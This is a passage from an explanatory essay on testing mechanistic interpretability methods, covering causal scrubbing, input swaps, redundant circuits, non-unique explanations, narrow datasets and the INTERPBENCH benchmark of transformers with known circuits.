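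The same freedom permits rewrites that explain nothing. If the dataset contains only the inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3, the researcher can replace the whole small network with a table of the outputs 0, 12, 42 and 90. A hypothesis about this table can score perfectly without describing any of the network's operations. If a model makes no errors on a dataset, its loss is always zero, and the researcher could replace the entire graph, including the loss, with the constant 0.

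Redwood's researchers bring up these rewrites themselves. They reply that causal scrubbing checks whether a given interpretation is faithful, and that they never intended it to generate interpretations or to pass only mechanistic ones. This is a fair account of the test, but it means that a hypothesis about a lookup table and one about attention heads can both score 100%, and a reader can tell them apart only by examining the rewritten graph.

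### Combinations that no single input produces

When x1 changes to 2 and the other copies stay at 1, f1 receives 4 + 1 = 5. If the data contains only whole numbers, f1 never receives 5 in an ordinary run, because A is always three times the input. Suppose a second network has the same f0 but a different f1, which squares multiples of 3 and returns 1,000 for any other number. On every whole number, the two networks have the same value at every node, including the output. Yet swapping x1 changes the output by 16 in the first network and by 991 in the second.

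In both networks, f1 responds to f0, but the size of the effect in the second network comes from a situation that never arises in use. Something similar could happen in a real network, since training adjusts the weights only for values that come up during training.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute about a related problem. An intervention can activate a dormant pathway, which has no influence in ordinary runs, and critics argue that the resulting explanation misrepresents the mechanism. One reply from supporters of distributed alignment search is that its explanations still let a researcher predict and manipulate the network. That may be enough for someone who wants to control the network, but it doesn't establish what the network does when nobody intervenes.

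The main defence of mixed inputs is that resampling, unlike setting values to zero or a mean, keeps each part realistic. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) gives an example of how much this matters. Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, answered ten two-option questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero lowered the margin (the logit difference between the correct option and the other) by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The result also carried over to new questions.

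But when the 12 neurons received their values from other capital questions, the margin barely changed. Their activations were nearly constant, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical deviation of 0.12 across questions. Zeroing had removed a fixed quantity that the answer depends on, and Yavuz found no evidence that the neurons carried information about the particular city. A researcher who had used only zeros and random neurons could easily have concluded that they did.

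Values that are each realistic can still form an unrealistic combination. In a second experiment, three models with 1 to 1.7 billion weights answered questions that take two steps, such as going from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. Yavuz ran each model on the first step alone, where the answer is "France", and copied the values of 12 selected neurons into the run on the full question. Most answers shifted toward the intermediate one, and Qwen3-1.7B answered "France". This shift alone does not establish that the neurons carry the intermediate answer, because part of the effect came from disrupting the correct answer, whatever the new values represented. Values from an unrelated two-step question also lowered the correct answer's margin, typically by 85% to 92% of its original size, although the estimates were very uncertain.

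Causal scrubbing preserves the normal combinations of the features named in the hypothesis but can break combinations that the hypothesis leaves out, and Redwood's researchers write that they aren't sure which correlations matter. A bad score can therefore mean that the hypothesis missed some information, or that the network works only when certain parts are consistent with each other. The hypothesis is incomplete in both cases, but each case needs a different correction. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues recommend giving all unimportant paths the same counterfactual input, which limits each mixture to two inputs but doesn't remove the problem.

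### Causes that cover for each other

Swapping the value on one path can leave the output unchanged even when the network uses that path, because another path may be enough to produce the same output. Suppose a network has two branches that each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output node takes the larger value. When the input is 1, swapping either branch to 0 leaves the output at 1, and only swapping both changes it. A researcher who tests one branch at a time will wrongly conclude that neither matters.

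The result depends on the direction of the swap, as the next table shows for three kinds of output node. AND outputs the smaller of the two values, and the last kind outputs their sum.

| Output node | Start from 1, swap one branch to 0 | Start from 1, swap both | Start from 0, swap one branch to 1 | Start from 0, swap both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 → 1 | 1 → 0 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
| AND | 1 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 1 |
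| Sum | 2 → 1 | 2 → 0 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 2 |

Single swaps starting from 0 reveal both branches of the OR but neither branch of the AND, so a researcher who runs single swaps in only one direction will miss one of these structures.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces the problem to David Lewis's 1973 theory of causation, which underlies these experiments. In this theory, an event depends on a cause if it would have happened with the cause but not without it. When two causes are present and each is sufficient, the event would still have happened if only one were missing, so it depends on neither. Lewis regarded such dependence as sufficient for causation but not necessary.

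*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues) uses both directions to sort the edges of a circuit. One search starts from the reference input and swaps in counterfactual values, and the other starts from the counterfactual input and restores the original values. The paper classifies edges that only the first search finds as AND, edges that only the second finds as OR, and edges that both find as additive. The two searches must keep about the same number of edges. Otherwise, the larger circuit contains additive edges that the smaller one lacks, and the method misclassifies them.

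Chen and colleagues checked the labels by removing one or two edges leading into the same component of GPT-2 Small on the names task. Removing one OR edge had little effect. Removing one AND edge did about as much damage as removing two, while removing two additive edges did much more damage than removing one. These results fit the labels, but the OR result is partly built into the method, because an edge counts as OR only if the first search missed it. The effects of removing pairs are better evidence. Chen and colleagues also report that OR edges typically connect several backup paths for the same function, while AND edges often connect different functions that are all necessary.

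Searching in two directions takes far less computation than testing combinations of edges. GPT-2 Small's graph has roughly 512 million pairs of edges and more than 5 trillion groups of three. But two directions may not be enough for a mixed structure, such as an OR whose branches each contain an AND. Turning the output off requires changing one input to each branch, and turning it on requires changing both inputs to one branch, so no single swap changes the output in either direction.

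Both branches of the OR run all the time, but other backups start working only after something else fails. Yavuz notes that the original study of the names task found backup heads that take over when researchers ablate the main ones. He also notes that later research described a "Hydra effect", in which later layers compensate for an ablated layer. Swaps avoid some of this compensation, as in Redwood's hypothetical network trained with dropout. But a real network might also respond to a value that conflicts with the rest of its activations, so a small effect after a swap doesn't rule out compensation.

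Mueller describes another way to miss a cause, even without redundancy. A boulder rolls toward a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder, and the survival depends on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived if the boulder had never moved. Similarly, an early component in a network can affect a later one that matters without having much effect on the output. A search that keeps only components with a direct effect on the output will leave out the early one.

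Mueller found an example in Pythia 70M, a small language model that can continue numbered lists. A published circuit for this behaviour included a feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing in the circuit led to that feature. Mueller repeated the search, measuring the feature's activation instead of the difference between two logits. This revealed features for individual numbers in the first layer, number sequences in the second, and increasing sequences in the third. In an explicit graph, a researcher can do the same by comparing the two graphs at an intermediate node as well as at the output.

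The new circuit produced by this approach included features for numbers inside citations, which may reflect the chosen texts more than how the model counts. Keeping every local influence would make the circuit too large to understand, so the researcher still has to decide which to leave out.

### Several explanations for the same results

Redundancy also makes explanations ambiguous. A circuit with only the first branch of the OR network gives the right output on both inputs, and so does a circuit with only the second. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows that also intervening on single components can resolve this ambiguity. In the OR network, swapping the first branch from 1 to 0 leaves the full network's output at 1 but changes the output of a circuit with only that branch to 0. Only the circuit with both branches matches the network after every such swap.

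Harder cases remain even with interventions. Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough for a program to list the possible explanations and test each one. Their first network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They tried two ways of explaining the network.

The first way was to find a circuit and then interpret its neurons. The program deleted neurons and connections in every possible combination and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. On average, a circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations as a series of logic gates. Even a single neuron can have more than one interpretation. If a neuron holds the sum of the two inputs, its value is 0, 1 or 2. It is an OR gate if both 1 and 2 count as "true", and an AND gate if only 2 does.

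The second way is more relevant to input swaps because it uses interchange interventions instead of deletion. The researchers started with a candidate algorithm and searched for groups of neurons that responded to swaps exactly as the algorithm predicted. There are many algorithms for XOR. One checks that at least one input is true and that the two aren't both true, and another checks whether the first is true without the second or the second without the first. With only two candidate algorithms, the researchers found 159 ways of matching an algorithm's steps to neurons that passed every test. Both algorithms had perfect matches, so the researchers could not tell which one the network used, even with swaps that should change the answer.

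They then varied the size of the hidden layers and trained networks on other logic gates. The median number of perfect matches was 8 with two neurons per layer and 3,700 with five. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. Preferring simpler explanations didn't narrow them down to one either.

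These networks differ from language models in ways that could matter. A logic gate has only four combinations of inputs, apart from the small amounts of noise added in training, so there are few swaps that could reject a hypothesis. A language model accepts vastly more inputs, but it also has vastly more places to look for a match. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge the difference in scale and argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks has to show why. They also tried a larger network, which distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone, though they tested the circuits by deletion.

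Yavuz looked for a similar ambiguity in language models by trying all 4,096 subsets of the 12 selected neurons for each two-step question. In many cases, two subsets that shared no neurons could each make the intermediate answer more likely than the correct one.

| Model | Questions where all 12 neurons changed the preferred answer | Of these, questions with two separate subsets that each did so |
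|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 | 7 |

It would be true in all of these cases to say that "these 12 neurons" change the answer, but it would suggest that the group is a single unit when a few of its neurons are often enough. Separate subsets were more common when the model was less sure of its answer. They existed for 13 of 15 questions with a margin below 4, but for only 4 of 13 with a higher margin. Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs confirmation. A subset also counted if it merely reversed the order of the two logits, and Yavuz didn't check whether the separate subsets changed the text the models wrote.

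One reply is that explanations don't need to be unique. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, named after Lagrange and Hamilton, that describe different quantities and make the same predictions. If several explanations predict how a network will respond, a researcher who only needs predictions can choose any of them. This reply depends on the explanations being interchangeable. In the copying study by Bayat Makou and colleagues, different circuits worked on each other's inputs. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which examines how circuits change with the researcher's choice of analysis, reports that its circuits were not functionally interchangeable.

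Méloux and colleagues also suggest stricter criteria for people who do want a unique explanation. A full causal abstraction would have to account for all of the network's states and show that any component it leaves out has no effect. These requirements would reject some explanations that currently pass. Méloux and colleagues leave open whether any realistic set of criteria would allow exactly one explanation.

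### Inputs outside the test

Every result also depends on which inputs the researcher tried. If the small network's data contains only 0 and 1, the hypothesis that f1 multiplies its input by 3 is correct for all of the data. But it fails on the input 2, as does the graph with one factor frozen at 3.

A mixed input could reveal the mistake without any new data. If the stored input is 1 but x2 changes to 0, then f1 receives 2 and outputs 4, while the hypothesis predicts 6. Such unusual combinations can mislead a researcher, but they also test the network's parts on values that the data never produces.

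A narrow dataset can also hide components that limit a rule of thumb. *Causal scrubbing* mentions heads in the names task that work against the heads promoting the correct name. These heads may be useful in other texts, where the rule suggests the wrong name, but they only reduce performance on data where the rule always works. An explanation that leaves them out can then appear to account for all of the network's performance, even though it overstates how much the rule contributes.

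Some researchers object to explanations based on narrow data because they want to know whether a model will be safe in situations that nobody has tested, and an explanation that is accurate on one kind of text may be misleading about the rest. For example, a component that seems to do addition when every input is a sum might mostly do something else on ordinary text. These researchers consider an incomplete explanation that holds for all inputs less dangerous than a complete one that fails when the inputs change.

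Defenders reply that an explanation of a behaviour must specify where the behaviour occurs. A network has many quirks that rarely affect its answers, and the data helps researchers separate these from the parts that matter. Knowing why a model does well on familiar data could also help researchers predict whether it will do well on new data.

The defence works for claims that stay within the tested data. It is weaker for some uses that Redwood's researchers hoped for, such as judging whether a model's internals imply bad behaviour that is rare or occurs only outside its training data. Causal scrubbing can make swaps only with the data it is given, so a high score doesn't by itself support such a judgement. Mueller recommends using more varied data to find causes, then testing the explanation on separate data that differs in controlled ways. In Rai and colleagues' study, many circuits failed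 to transfer between versions of a task, which suggests that this second step is necessary.

### Testing the methods on known circuits

Researchers can also check their methods on networks whose circuits they chose in advance. *INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) presents 86 such networks, all small transformers. Most are based on short programs that an existing tool can compile directly into a transformer. The compiled transformers have known circuits, but they look very different from trained ones because most of their weights are zero. The researchers therefore trained new transformers to follow the same circuits.

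During training, a program makes the same interchange intervention on the chosen circuit and the transformer, and penalises any difference between their outputs. An earlier version of this procedure did only that, so components outside the intended circuit could still influence the answer. Gupta and colleagues added a step that swaps values in components outside the circuit and penalises any change in the output. They trained each of the 16 main models until it passed both kinds of test on all the validation data.

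With these networks, a researcher can count how many edges a search method wrongly includes or leaves out. On the 16 main models, Conmy and colleagues' automatic search clearly did better than subnetwork probing, a method that learns which components to keep. The two had looked about equally good in an earlier comparison, which relied partly on circuits people had found by hand. Edge attribution patching did poorly with a single slope, but was statistically indistinguishable from the automatic search when it averaged several slopes. The researchers noticed that slopes in these models were unusually small, possibly because of how the models were trained, so the ranking may not hold for ordinary networks.

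The models are less useful for testing swaps themselves. Their training defines which components belong to the circuit by how the output responds to swaps, so recovering the circuit with swaps can't show that swaps would find the true mechanism of an ordinary network. When Gupta and colleagues set values to zero instead of swapping them (zero ablation), some components outside the circuits affected the output. They say that the intended circuits may not be entirely true, or that zero ablation may be unreliable. Components outside the circuit may also affect the output on inputs from outside the task.

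The training also doesn't ensure that the intended circuit is the only valid explanation. The penalties push a transformer to match one circuit but don't penalise it for matching others as well, and Méloux and colleagues found that several circuits often fit the same network. A search that returned a different valid circuit would get a low score.

Each of these models also performs only one task, whereas a language model uses the same components for many. Gupta and colleagues treat the benchmark as a minimum standard, reasoning that a method that fails on such simple networks will not produce faithful circuits in the largest language models. That argument is weaker for methods that rely on slopes, because the small slopes in these models might make such a method fail even if it would work on a network with ordinary training.
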